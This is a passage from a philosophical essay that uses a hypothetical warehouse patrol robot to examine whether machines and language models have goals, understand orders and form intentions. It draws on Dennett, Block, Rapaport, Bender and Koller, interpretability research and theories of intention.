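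Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something objective. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But if they don't see that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern. Similarly, the cleaner in the warehouse could explain about her badge in English or Polish, or write it on a box, and the human guard would let her go in each case. The Martians could calculate each case separately without noticing what the cases have in common.

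Dennett also imagines a contest between a Martian and a human. They listen as a woman answers the telephone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner within the hour and asks him to buy wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating how the car will avoid a collision at a junction five miles away. To the Martian, the human's success would look like magic. Dennett concludes that we can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact.

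In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains what makes a pattern real using 900-dot pictures of black and white bars with different amounts of random noise added. Describing a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A picture with little noise can be described in fewer bits by stating that ten black dots alternate with ten white ones and then listing the exceptions. As the noise increases, the list of exceptions grows until this description saves nothing. Dennett says that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anybody has found that description.

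By this definition, the same data can contain more than one real pattern. Suppose Jones and Brown are betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to do more calculation. Either method could make its user rich. The guard and the engineer differ in a similar way when they predict the patrol robot. The engineer will be right more often, but the guard's pattern can still be real.

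Recognising a pattern can make prediction much easier, as the Game of Life shows. The game is a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one rule about their neighbours. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer from about ten trillion of these cells. We could predict its next move exactly by applying the rule to every cell over hundreds of thousands of steps. Or we could look for a good chess move and expect the computer to play it, which is far quicker but less certain.

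Fodor held that beliefs are real only if there is a matching pattern of structures in the brain. In 1981 Dennett thought some version of this would probably prove true, but he considers it a separate claim. If the intentional stance predicts the trained version well, the pattern in its behaviour is real whether or not anyone finds a goal represented in its network. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a more realist test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a particular pattern. If the pattern is clearly present, a short program is enough to interpret it. This would presumably exclude Searle's wall that runs WordStar, since an observer would need an enormous list of labels to find the program there.

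### The robot that shoots at blue

A pattern in a robot's behavior can hold in one building but not in another. Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a robot with a camera and a laser that moves forward, scans the scene and fires at any area that looks blue enough. Anyone watching would conclude that its goal is to reduce the amount of blue in the world.

Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector displays a hologram of a blue object. Destroying the projector would get rid of the blue, but the robot ignores it and fires at the hologram, with no effect. It does this every time it enters the room. Giving the robot human-level intelligence in a side module and teaching it how projectors work makes no difference, because its program still makes it fire at whatever looks blue. If someone fits a lens that makes yellow things look blue, it fires at yellow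 things. Alexander concludes that the robot never had the goal of getting rid of blue. The people who built it may have had that goal, but they programmed in only a rule for shooting.

We can work out how strong this evidence is by comparing two hypotheses. The first is that the robot follows a rule to shoot whatever looks blue. The second is that it wants less blue in the world and understands projectors. Suppose each hypothesis gives the action it favours a probability of 0.95. Both favour shooting an ordinary blue box. In the hologram room, the first favours shooting the hologram, but the second favours shooting the projector, which leaves a probability of 0.05 for shooting the hologram.

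| What the robot does | Probability if it follows the rule | Probability if it wants less blue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots a blue box once | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Shoots the hologram once | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 |
| Shoots the hologram three times | 0.857 | 0.000125 | 6,859 |

The last ratio is 19 × 19 × 19. Someone who first thought the goal was a thousand times more likely than the rule should now think the rule is about seven times more likely than the goal. A thousand shots at blue boxes wouldn't have changed those odds, because both hypotheses predict them equally well. To find out whether a machine has a goal, we need to observe it in conditions where pursuing the goal and following the rule lead to different actions. These will often be conditions that its designers didn't plan for.

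The figure of 6,859 depends on treating the shots as independent. A robot that wanted less blue but thought holograms were solid would make the same mistake each time, so the second and third shots would add little evidence. The figure also depends on which hypotheses we compare. In a comment on Alexander's post, Wei Dai imagines a robot that really aims to reduce blue, but sees the world as a flat grid of coloured cells and always expects a blue cell to change colour when shot. This robot would behave exactly like Alexander's. Shots at the hologram therefore favour the rule over a goal combined with accurate beliefs, but not over a goal combined with the false belief Wei Dai describes.

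We could defend almost any goal in this way by adding a suitable false belief. But a robot with ordinary beliefs should change its behaviour when it sees that its shots have no effect. If nothing can correct the supposed belief, we can predict the robot's behaviour just as well from the rule alone, and McCarthy's seventh criterion gives us a reason to leave the belief out.

The patrol robot needs a similar test. As long as the warehouse has one exit, "it wants to keep people without badges inside" and "it drives to the exit when it sees someone without a badge" predict the same behaviour. Suppose builders open a second door at the loading bay, and someone without a badge walks towards it. The rule version will drive to the old exit and stop there while the person leaves. The trained version could do the same, or it could go to the loading bay and block the new door. If every simulated building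 had only one exit, the network could have earned the same reward by learning to keep people in or by learning to park in that doorway.

The language version might block the loading bay, especially if a supervisor had told it about the new door. If it also locked a gate when it couldn't reach a door in time, its actions would have little in common except that they kept the person in. Bennett's unity condition would then support saying that it wanted to keep the person in. Blocking the new door once wouldn't be enough, because a robot that always drove to the nearest open door could do that too.

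### Measuring goal-directedness

Several groups have developed formal measures from the same idea. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) stays closest to Dennett. Its method starts from a system's behaviour, such as an object's path through a simple grid world. It compares descriptions of the system as a device, which map its inputs directly to outputs, with descriptions of it as an agent, which specify what it is optimising. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate a probability that the system is an agent. This extends the comparison for the blue-shooting robot to many possible rules and goals. *Agents and Devices* calls the probability subjective because it also depends on how likely each description seemed beforehand.

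*Discovering Agents* (Kenton and colleagues, 2022) uses experiments as well as observation. Its algorithm takes the probabilities of different outcomes when an experimenter sets some variables to chosen values. Some of these variables describe how other parts of the system work, such as whether a robot in a doorway can stop anyone. For each pair of variables, the algorithm changes one while holding everything else fixed, and checks whether the probabilities for the other change. It returns a causal graph with labelled arrows, which is correct if the experimenter can intervene on every mechanism.

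*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the informal definition behind this method, that agents are systems that would change their policy if they were aware that their decisions affected the world differently. Whether the trained version meets this definition depends on whether we count the training process as part of the system. If people in the simulation could climb over the robot, training would produce a different way of stopping them. But once the engineers have fixed the settings, the network alone will keep parking in the doorway even if everyone climbs over it. In the rule version, the programmers would be the ones to adapt.

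*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) defines a measure of how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It takes a causal model of the situation, the system's policy and a utility function, which assigns a score to each outcome. It returns a number that reflects how much better we can predict the system's actions by assuming that it seeks high scores. The number is zero if the system can't influence the outcomes in question, so it is zero for a lectern and the goal of staying where it is.

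A measure of this kind also has to deal with invented goals. Whatever the patrol robot does, we can make up a utility function that rewards exactly those movements. Alexander makes the same complaint about saying that his robot has the goal of reducing whatever looks blue to it, except holograms. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by letting researchers leave the system's own actions out of the utility function. The patrol robot's score could then depend on whether people without badges were still inside, but not on whether it had driven to the exit.

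A robot may also fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore compares a model's performance on a task with what its separately measured abilities would allow. A model scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities and 0 if it does no better than chance. Suppose the patrol robot would keep 20 per cent of people in by driving at random and could keep 80 per cent in with its cameras and top speed. If it keeps 65 per cent in, it scores 0.75, because it has gained 45 of the possible 60 percentage points above chance. Since the tester chooses the task, the score measures how fully the robot pursues a given goal, not which goals it has.

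Wei Dai's robot had a different problem, a false picture of the world. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines both an agent's behaviour and its internal states, and assesses the behaviour against the agent's beliefs as well as the facts. If the patrol robot drives to a door that builders have bricked up, it may be pursuing its goal with an outdated map. According to the paper, experiments on behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent pursues the goal optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments. Patrol robots are unlikely to meet these assumptions.

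*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) denies that any such measure could be objective. It argues that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Dennett could reply that although we choose the model, how well it fits is still a fact about the system. The objection is stronger when two models with different goals fit equally well. Dennett accepts that there may then be no fact about which goal the system has.

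### Block's lookup table

Ned Block's lookup-table machine is the strongest objection to Dennett's claim. In 1981, Block imagined programmers writing down every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one speaker sounds like an ordinary person. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that matches everything typed so far and types the next line from it. The machine could answer like Block's Aunt Bertha, and anyone could predict its answers by asking what she would believe and want. But Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

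Block thought that the same method could control a whole body. A table for the patrol robot would list a movement for every possible sequence of camera pictures and sounds, including those from the night when builders opened a second door. Testing the robot in new conditions therefore wouldn't reveal that it was using a table.

To work out the size of such a table, McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, limits each message to 500 characters, made up mostly of common words, and estimates that there are about 3.3 × 10^367 possible messages. The volume of the observable universe is only about 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, a unit far smaller than an atom, so even the replies to the first message wouldn't fit in it. For a conversation of 50 exchanges, McDermott puts the number of entries at about 10^17,500, though (10^367)^50 is 10^18,350.

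So no real robot could work this way. A robot that copes with a wide range of new situations must work out its responses from something much more compact than a list of them. But this doesn't fully answer Block, who suggested that the table might fit in a universe where matter was infinitely divisible. Dennett claims that predictability is all there is to having beliefs, and a single possible counterexample would refute that claim even if nobody could build it.

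McDermott therefore also asks where the table would come from. If actors had imagined every conversation in advance, he argues, the machine would only be passing on their thoughts after a delay, like a radio. But the table could also come from a program that modelled a person's mind. A program that runs for an hour can go through only a finite number of states, so another program could in principle convert it into a table. If the original program had beliefs, McDermott sees no reason to deny them to the table, which would be the same program in another form that could run for less time. He concludes that we can't just assume the table machine is unintelligent.

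McDermott is right that calling the machine a mere table settles nothing, but converting a program into a table may remove something that matters. In an ordinary program, the cleaner's different ways of explaining about her badge could all put the robot into the same state. That state could then affect whether it let her out, what it told the guard and how it greeted her the next night. In the table, each explanation leads to a separate set of entries, and no shared state makes those entries agree. The machine deals with every case separately, as the Martians do, although its behaviour shows the pattern.

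A functionalist can therefore deny that the table has the belief, because no state in it plays the belief's causal role. Dennett's claim does not distinguish the table from a system that has such a state. If the functionalist is right, the guard's successful predictions do not make it true that the patrol robot has beliefs. They are still good evidence that it has states that play the causal role of beliefs, because a table that produced the same behavior would be too big to fit in the warehouse.

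## What it would take for a robot to understand its orders

A jay or a sheepdog can have states that work like beliefs without knowing any words. To understand an order, though, the patrol robot would have to work out from the words what the speaker wants done, and the words seldom state all of it.

Suppose the language version has stopped the cleaner at the exit and called the guard, who is across town. She tells it, "Let nobody out until the police arrive," and hangs up. Ten minutes later, with the police still on their way, a stack of pallets catches fire. The cleaner is coughing, and the robot is standing in front of the only exit.

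A human guard with the same order would let the cleaner out. The order doesn't mention fires, but someone who gives an order like this wants people kept for questioning, not burned. In linguistics, pragmatics is the study of how context adds to what our words mean. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kennington, 2026) gives the example of shouting "What are you doing?!" at someone who is hammering nails into an expensive coffee table. The shouter is also asking why the person is doing it, and making it clear that the hammering is unwelcome.

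If the robot rolls aside, it has done the right thing, but that alone doesn't show it understood the order. Its makers might have wired a smoke detector to its wheels so that it leaves any doorway when the detector goes off, whatever its orders. If it stays where it is, it may still have understood, just as a cruel human guard could understand the order perfectly and use its wording as an excuse to stay.

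### An order and its purpose

In *Computers Are Syntax All the Way Down*, Rapaport (2018) distinguishes instructions of the form "Do A" from instructions of the form "In order to accomplish goal G, do A". Someone can do A correctly and still miss the goal. In an example he reports, a cook on the Moon follows a recipe for hollandaise sauce exactly, but the ingredients don't combine into a sauce there. Similarly, a robot that keeps blocking the exit while the fire spreads has followed its instruction but missed the goal.

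Rapaport once tried to do the morning paperwork and banking for his wife's new restaurant from her written instructions. They were detailed but had gaps, and he felt he needed to know the reason for each task to fill them. He concluded that she had given him only a sketch of an algorithm. He thinks he could have done the job without asking why if she had specified every detail.

The guard could fill one gap in her order by adding "unless there is a fire". But there might be a gas leak, a flood or a heart attack instead, and the exception would need exceptions of its own, since a thief could light a small fire to get out. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) distinguishes memorising answers from knowing a subject. On its definition, a system memorises if its description has to grow with the number of its answers, and knows a subject if a description of fixed length gives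 correct answers to an unlimited range of questions. A table of single-digit products doesn't contain 34 × 182, and a bigger table will still leave out some products, but a short procedure for multiplying covers them all. The guard's list of emergencies is like the table, because however long it gets, it will leave some out. A robot that worked from the purpose of the order could deal with a gas leak that nobody had mentioned.

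Choi also claims that syntax is enough for meaning wherever we can specify which outputs are correct, so Searle's premise to the contrary is false in those cases. Searle's supporters will object that Choi has defined meaning as whatever arrangement of steps produces correct outputs. The definition also fits orders less well than sums, because nobody can specify in advance exactly how much smoke should make a guard let a suspect go.

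### Ability, model and experience

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace the disputes about these models to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Three accounts of understanding differ on whether a robot that clears the exit understands its order.

On one account, understanding a sentence is the ability to apply it, explain it and correct one's use of it. The robot would have to show this ability in many situations. It should stay put if the smoke turns out to be steam from a kettle. Once the police have arrived, it should let the cleaner go without a new order, because its order was to keep her only until then. If she asks why she has to wait, it should be able to tell her. And if the guard rings back to say that she meant only the man hiding in the office, the robot should let the cleaner out, and do the same for a delivery driver.

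A robot might understand its orders in some ways but not others. Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, criticise the assumption that understanding is a single thing that a system either has or lacks. Their example is the word "door". Using it correctly in sentences is one sign of understanding it, and pointing out a door is another. But if a person carrying something heavy looks at you and calls out "Door!", they would normally expect you to see that they need help and open the door, rather than just point at it.

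Sahlgren and Carlsson call these kinds of understanding structural, referential, social and performative. A robot with only the structural kind could use its loudspeaker to tell everyone to leave a burning building while it kept blocking the door.

An internal-model account also requires the robot to have internal states that stand for the cleaner, the exit, the fire and the police, and that are related to one another as those things are. If the sprinklers put the fire out, a single change in the model should affect where the robot drives, what it says to the cleaner and what it reports to the guard. Block's lookup table fails this requirement because its entries are all separate.

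On a conscious-grasp account, understanding involves experience, such as what it is like when a sentence in a foreign language begins to make sense. Someone who thinks understanding depends on such experiences will say that a robot without them has not understood the order, however well it deals with the fire.

| How the robot comes to clear the exit | Ability account | Internal-model account | Conscious-grasp account |
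|---|---|---|---|
| A smoke detector controls its wheels | Has not understood | Has not understood | Has not understood |
| It looks up a response for every possible situation, and always copes | Has understood | Has not understood | Has understood only if it consciously grasps the order |
| It uses a model of the warehouse and of what the guard wants, and always copes | Has understood | Has understood | Has understood only if it consciously grasps the order |

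No real robot could store such a table, so one that always coped would probably have some kind of internal model. In practice, then, the ability and internal-model accounts will often agree. But supporters of the conscious-grasp account can't learn much from how the robot handles the fire unless they have an independent reason to think that a robot that behaves this way has experiences.

### Meaning from relations among symbols

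An internal model seems to consist of more symbols. Searle would ask how the symbols for the fire and the exit could mean anything to the robot just because it relates them to one another. Rapaport replies that people, too, only relate internal symbols to one another.

Rapaport (2007), in *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room*, calls his theory syntactic semantics. In his terms, syntax concerns relations among the members of one set, while semantics concerns relations between two sets, such as words and the things they stand for. His argument runs roughly as follows:

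1. A thinker has direct access only to its internal representatives of things, and not to the things themselves.
2. So when it connects a word with a thing, it connects its representative of the word with its representative of the thing.
3. Both representatives belong to a single set, the thinker's own internal states.
4. Relations within a single set are syntactic, so the connection that lets the thinker understand the word is syntactic too.

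Helen Keller, the American writer, grew up deaf and blind. Her teacher, Anne Sullivan, spelled "w-a-t-e-r" into one of her hands while water poured over the other. Keller wrote that she then knew the word meant the cool something that was flowing over her hand. Rapaport points out that no water entered her brain. Some neurons fired because of the water and others because of the spelling, and she learned to connect them. When the language version connects the word "fire" with the camera's picture of the burning pallets, it also connects one group of internal states with another.

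This raises the question of how Keller understood the states that represented water. If a thinker understood everything in terms of something else, the explanation would never end. Rapaport thinks it ends with a system that the thinker understands in terms of itself, through the relations among its parts. He describes a program that used such relations to work out the meaning of an unfamiliar word, "brachet", from a passage about King Arthur and some background information, such as that only hounds bay. The program defined a brachet as a small, white, valuable hound that can bite, bay and hunt. The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines it as a kind of hound that hunts by scent.

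Someone might object that these relations form a closed circle, like Harnad's Chinese dictionary. Rapaport answers that the brain is closed in the same way, because all its information about the outside world takes the form of neurons firing.

The philosopher Jason Ford objected that Searle and Rapaport use "syntax" and "semantics" in different senses. Rapaport (2010), in *Yes, She Was!*, replied that Ford had misunderstood him, but the objection has some merit. The symbols in Searle's room come without any interpretation, whereas Rapaport calls a relation syntactic if it holds within one set, even if the members of that set already mean something. Keller's experience of water may have been about water before she knew the word, in which case the word could have got its meaning from the experience. Jahren (1990), in *Can semantics be syntactic?*, objects more broadly that Rapaport's arguments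 seem convincing only because they assume the foundations of strong AI.

Even if a thinker has access only to its own states, those states alone may not determine what its words mean. Suppose engineers connect the language version to a perfect simulation of the warehouse. Its internal states are related to one another as before, but no real fire causes any of them. Rapaport accepts that real water caused some of Keller's neurons to fire, but says this has no bearing on how she interpreted the word "water". He may be right about how she came to connect the word with what she felt, but relations among her neurons don't seem enough to explain why her thought was about water.

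Rapaport's theory doesn't imply that language models understand. He claimed that a suitable kind of symbol manipulation is enough for understanding, and a model might do the wrong kind. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, says that these models work syntactically but that it is "not at all clear" that they understand language. He quotes the observation that predicting the next word differs from predicting what would make a true statement. People may write "pigs fly" more often than "pigs walk", although only the second is true.

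### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Rapaport's in *Climbing towards NLU*, published when the debate was mainly about models trained on text alone. They argued that a system trained only on form (the text itself) cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. In their view, to understand a piece of text is to pair it with the right meaning, which usually involves working out what the speaker or writer intends.

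Bender and Koller imagined a super-intelligent octopus that intercepts the messages between two people, learns the patterns in them and eventually pretends to be one of the two. The other person then asks how to use some sticks to defend against a bear. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, and it can't work out from the messages what the words stand for. Bender and Koller used the story to argue that the octopus can't learn what symbols mean just by manipulating them.

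Sahlgren and Carlsson agree that an octopus that had learned only from those two people would be stuck. But they ask what would happen if it had also tapped a transatlantic internet cable for some 20 years. It might then have read enough about bears to suggest something sensible. Today's chatbots can give advice on questions like this, so the story is a poor guide to how well a system trained on text will perform. Bender and Koller could reply that the octopus still wouldn't know what its advice meant. But they would then say the same whether it succeeded or failed, so its failure with the bear isn't evidence for their view.

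Sahlgren and Carlsson also think that Bender and Koller overemphasise intentions. A simple scripted chatbot that rings a restaurant to book a table has a plan and can sort replies by what the other speaker wants. If understanding mainly meant recognising intentions, this chatbot would understand language better than a model that does almost as well as humans on reading-comprehension tests. They take this to show that the two systems shouldn't be ranked on a single scale.

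The argument from form doesn't apply directly to the language version of the patrol robot, because its model can also process camera images. Sahlgren and Carlsson think that a model trained on words and images learns the structure of both, and can so match the word "door" with an image of a door. They call this visual understanding, though they hesitate to call it referential. A defender of Bender and Koller might say that an image file is only another kind of form. But light from actual doors produced many of the images of doors, while the spelling of "door" has no such connection with them.

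Training on movement could add information about what happens when the robot acts. Nunes and Antunes hold that grounding a symbol requires an agent to experience situations where the symbol is relevant, and that the agent's goals determine what is relevant. If a robot's only goal in training was to keep people inside, it might learn to treat a fire as something that makes people push harder against the robot. To learn why the guard cares about fires, it would also need goals that made people's safety matter.

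Engineers could change one thing at a time to test whether such a robot had learned to follow the order or only a routine. They could stage the fire with cardboard instead of pallets, use a building with a different exit or have the guard say "Keep everyone there for the police". A robot that coped with new fires and buildings but not with the new wording would have learned little about orders, even if it had learned a good deal about fires.

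### Looking for a model inside

The internal-model account can also draw on mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out how trained networks produce their outputs. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use findings from this field to argue that language models have three kinds of understanding. In the fire case, these would be:

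- Conceptual understanding, which connects different signs of the same thing. The flames on camera, the word "fire" and the cleaner's shout in Polish would all activate the same internal state.
- State-of-the-world understanding, which connects concepts into facts and keeps track of changes. The robot would represent the fire as being in aisle six and the cleaner as being at the exit.
- Principled understanding, which replaces many separate facts with a rule that explains them. The robot might represent an order to hold people as no longer applying when holding them would put their lives in danger.

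The best-known evidence for the first kind comes from Templeton and colleagues, who in 2024 studied Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. They found an internal state that became active when the model received a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge or a description of it in any of several languages. In 2025, Tarng and colleagues described a similar state for eyes, which responded even to the colon in a typed smiley and to computer code that draws an eye.

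Researchers call such states features and usually think of them as directions. The activity of the units in one layer of a network is a list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each unit. The more the arrow points in a feature's direction, the more active that feature is.

Suppose a layer has just two units, with "fire" as the direction (1, 0) and "sunset" as the direction (0.6, 0.8). If a red sky in the skylight activates "sunset" with a strength of 5, the activity of the units is (3, 4). The strength along the "fire" direction is then 3, even though there is no fire. In a layer with many units, a network can keep most directions nearly at right angles. If the two directions were 88 degrees apart, the same sunset would activate "fire" with a strength of less than 0.2. A network can therefore store more features than it has units, with a little interference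 between them.

This overlap makes it hard to tell what a single unit does, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. But Beckmann and Queloz mention cases where the features didn't hold up on new data, where people misread what a feature stood for, and where a feature was only a statistical artefact.

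A probe is a simpler tool, a small program that learns to read a particular fact from a network's activity. Researchers have used probes to find information about latitude, longitude and historical periods in the language model Llama-2. If a probe could tell from the patrol robot's network activity whether there was a fire, even in situations the probe wasn't trained on, then the activity would contain that information, though the robot might not be using it. A sceptic could add that any efficient predictor will develop internal quantities that correlate with whatever produced its data. A state that merely correlates with fires isn't yet about fires in the way that the guard's concept is.

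Beckmann and Queloz therefore look for more than a correlation. The feature should be specific, so that it reaches its highest activity only for fires and not for orange jackets. Templeton's team found that the Golden Gate Bridge feature passed this test. The feature should also help cause the behaviour it is supposed to explain. When the team forced the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

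That experiment shows the feature can control what the model writes. It is weaker evidence about what the feature does at normal strength, because the team pushed the feature far outside its usual range. A better test for the patrol robot would be to switch off its "fire" feature while the pallets burned. If the robot then stayed in the doorway, but left when the engineers restored the feature, we would have good reason to think the feature normally helped it respond to fires. This result would support the internal-model account's case for understanding, but it would not show that the robot experienced anything.

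Beckmann and Queloz illustrate principled understanding with grokking, in which a network that seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples suddenly starts to solve new ones. The network usually becomes simpler inside as this happens, which suggests that a compact method has replaced many stored answers.

Beckmann and Queloz think such methods can exist in the same model as cruder ones, such as memorised passages and rough rules of thumb. The language version might therefore work out what to do in a fire but deal with a gas leak by repeating part of a safety leaflet. Evidence that it understood the order in one emergency would then give the guard little reason to think it understood the order in the other.

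### Cappelen and Dever go the whole hog

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend a much bolder view, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent on a par with humans. They start with ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands the question when someone asks it for the capital of France. They then argue that such abilities are connected, so that something that understands and answers questions also has beliefs, for example, and something with beliefs and goals can act on them. They say the argument doesn't depend on functionalism. They also argue that mechanistic interpretability can't help us discover the mental states of language models.

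On Cappelen and Dever's approach, we could watch the patrol robot clear the exit, hear it explain that the guard wouldn't have wanted anyone to burn, and conclude that it had understood her order. They call the objection that its model only predicts the next piece of text an instance of the "just an X" fallacy. A hundred-dollar bill is a piece of dyed linen and cotton, but it doesn't follow that it is just that and has no value. A more careful sceptic might say that text prediction fully explains what the model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that if what the model does includes understanding questions, the sceptic has admitted that it understands them, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed what was in dispute.

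They also deny that poor performance shows the absence of a mind. Children sometimes give irrelevant answers or burst into tears because an imaginary friend told them to, but nobody concludes that they have no thoughts. If the robot once kept the cleaner inside because it mistook a fire for a sunset, that wouldn't prove that it never understood anything.

Cappelen and Dever are right about both fallacies, but their own case depends on the observation that the machine understands. A bystander who heard the robotic dog in Atlanta warn off two suspected burglars could have reported just as confidently that the dog knew they shouldn't be there. On learning that a person was speaking through the dog, the bystander would have to withdraw the report. Similarly, the observation that the patrol robot understood its order is evidence, but facts about how the robot produced its answer could overturn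 it. Cappelen and Dever therefore can't set aside the machine's inner workings, and people finding it natural to say that the robot understands doesn't settle whether it does.

It also isn't enough that the robot's words make sense. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) discusses a doctor who accidentally says something without meaning it. The words still have their ordinary meaning, and a nurse could act on them. If the robot announces that the cleaner may leave because there is a fire, the cleaner can understand the sentence and run, whether or not the robot understood anything. Cappelen and Dever make a further claim about the speaker, that ChatGPT means what it says.

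*Reflecting on Language and Cognition in Large Language Models* takes a more practical approach, focusing on when it is reasonable for people to think of these models as having understanding and leaving aside whether the understanding is "real". The guard has to decide something similar before she hangs up. If the robot has coped with many different drills, and engineers have found that the same internal state guides both what it says about a fire and what it does about one, she has good reason to rely on it to interpret her order sensibly, even if she doesn't know whether it is conscious.

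## Whether a robot can form intentions

A robot could understand the order to let nobody out without intending to carry it out, just as a guard who is about to resign may understand the orders she ignores. Having a goal isn't the same as having an intention either. If the night manager knows she can't both go home early and be there when the police arrive, she can still want both, but she can't sensibly intend both. So even if the best way to predict the patrol robot's behavior is to assume that it wants to keep people without badges inside, we can still ask whether it ever intends to keep anyone in.

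### Causes and commitments

Donald Davidson, who invented Swampman, explained intention by what causes an action. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, sets out his view. Someone does A with the intention of doing B if and only if:

1. She has a favourable attitude towards doing B.
2. She believes that by doing A she will do B.
3. This attitude and this belief cause her to do A in the right way.

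The words "in the right way" exclude accidents. Davidson imagined a climber who could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion. The thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. His wish to live and his belief about the rope cause him to let go, but he doesn't do it intentionally. Something similar could happen to the patrol robot. Suppose that working out how to keep the cleaner in overheats a circuit, and the fault jerks the robot into the doorway. The robot's goal has helped cause it to keep her in, but only by accident.

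Davidson's conditions apply to someone who is already acting, but people also intend to do things in the future. The American philosopher Michael Bratman therefore treats an intention as a commitment. Once a guard has decided to cover the loading bay, she stops comparing it with the main exit and starts thinking about how to get there. She also rejects plans that would require her to be elsewhere. She may change her mind, but she needs a reason to reconsider.

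A robot without commitments could keep switching between plans without completing any of them. Suppose a thief is standing halfway between two doors, and the robot has time to block only one. Every second, it estimates the value of blocking each door and heads for the one with the higher value. At first the estimates are 8.1 for the main exit and 7.9 for the loading bay, but then the thief shifts his weight and they swap. If they keep swapping, the robot may turn back and forth until he leaves. A committed robot would keep heading for the door it chose first unless the difference became large enough to justify switching.

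In 1990, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned this idea into a logic for artificial agents that defines intention as choice with commitment. In their theory, a committed agent doesn't drop a goal until it believes it has achieved the goal or never will. But it needn't intend the side effects it expects. The robot may expect its wheels to mark the floor, but if the floor stays clean, it won't go back to mark it.

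*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference abstract, challenges Bratman's claims that an intention ends deliberation and then turns the agent's attention from ends to means. It appeals to model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns the likely effects of its actions, simulates sequences of actions and compares their expected results. A security robot that worked this way would compare blocking the loading bay via aisle six with blocking the main exit via aisle two, and so choose its end and its means together.

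Such a system may well choose that way, and people often do too. For example, someone's decision to visit a friend can depend on the trains. But the robot could run excellent simulations every second and still keep turning between two doors, because it gives no weight to the choice it has already made. Bratman's theory explains why that matters.

### Baker's argument from the first person

The American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1981 that computers can't act at all, because they can't form intentions. Her argument was:

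1. To be an agent, a thing must be able to form intentions.
2. To form intentions, it must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack an irreducible first-person perspective.
4. So machines are not agents.

Berkich notes that Baker wanted to show that machines could never be agents, which requires the stronger premise that they necessarily lack a first-person perspective.

Baker based premise 2 on the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda's account of intention, on which to intend to do A is to think "I shall do A" and endorse the thought. No description can replace the word "I" in that thought. Oedipus can demand that someone find the killer of Laius without realising that he is the killer. Likewise, the robot in aisle six might accept that the robot in aisle six should move, but stay where it is because it doesn't realise that it is that robot. Baker added that a thing with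 this first-person perspective can think of its thoughts as its own. In support of premise 3, she claimed that no amount of third-person information compels a shift to first-person knowledge, and that a program can only process third-person information.

Berkich mainly replies that an agent can form an intention without thinking "I". Davidson's conditions require a belief about the agent, that by doing A *she* will do B. But Berkich argues that a robot could believe, of the thing that is in fact itself, that by rolling to the exit it will keep the cleaner in. The robot would have to represent itself, but it wouldn't have to be self-conscious. He adds that Castañeda's account is too demanding even for people, since a caveman who had to endorse the thought "I shall climb this tree" before escaping a sabre-toothed tiger would lose precious seconds.

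But a belief that happens to be about the robot itself won't be enough. Suppose the warehouse stores mirrors, and the robot sees in one of them a robot heading for the wrong door. It reports that the robot in the mirror should turn round, and drives on. Its belief is about itself, but doesn't help it steer. The robot also needs a representation with a special connection to its own wheels, such as the dot that marks its position on its map. If the dot is heading for the wrong door, the control program turns the wheels. The robot doesn't need the word "I" for this, but it does need that connection, which no description of a robot in aisle six could provide.

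In later work, Baker distinguished a robust first-person perspective, which includes a concept of oneself, from a rudimentary one, which doesn't. Her example of the rudimentary perspective is a dog that wants a bone she buried earlier. The dog digs in the right place because she reasons from where she is, although she has no concept of herself. Baker connected this perspective with minimal agency, which she attributed to infants and nonhuman animals. Berkich suggests that extending the distinction to artefacts could allow for minimal agency in machines, while reserving the robust perspective for persons.

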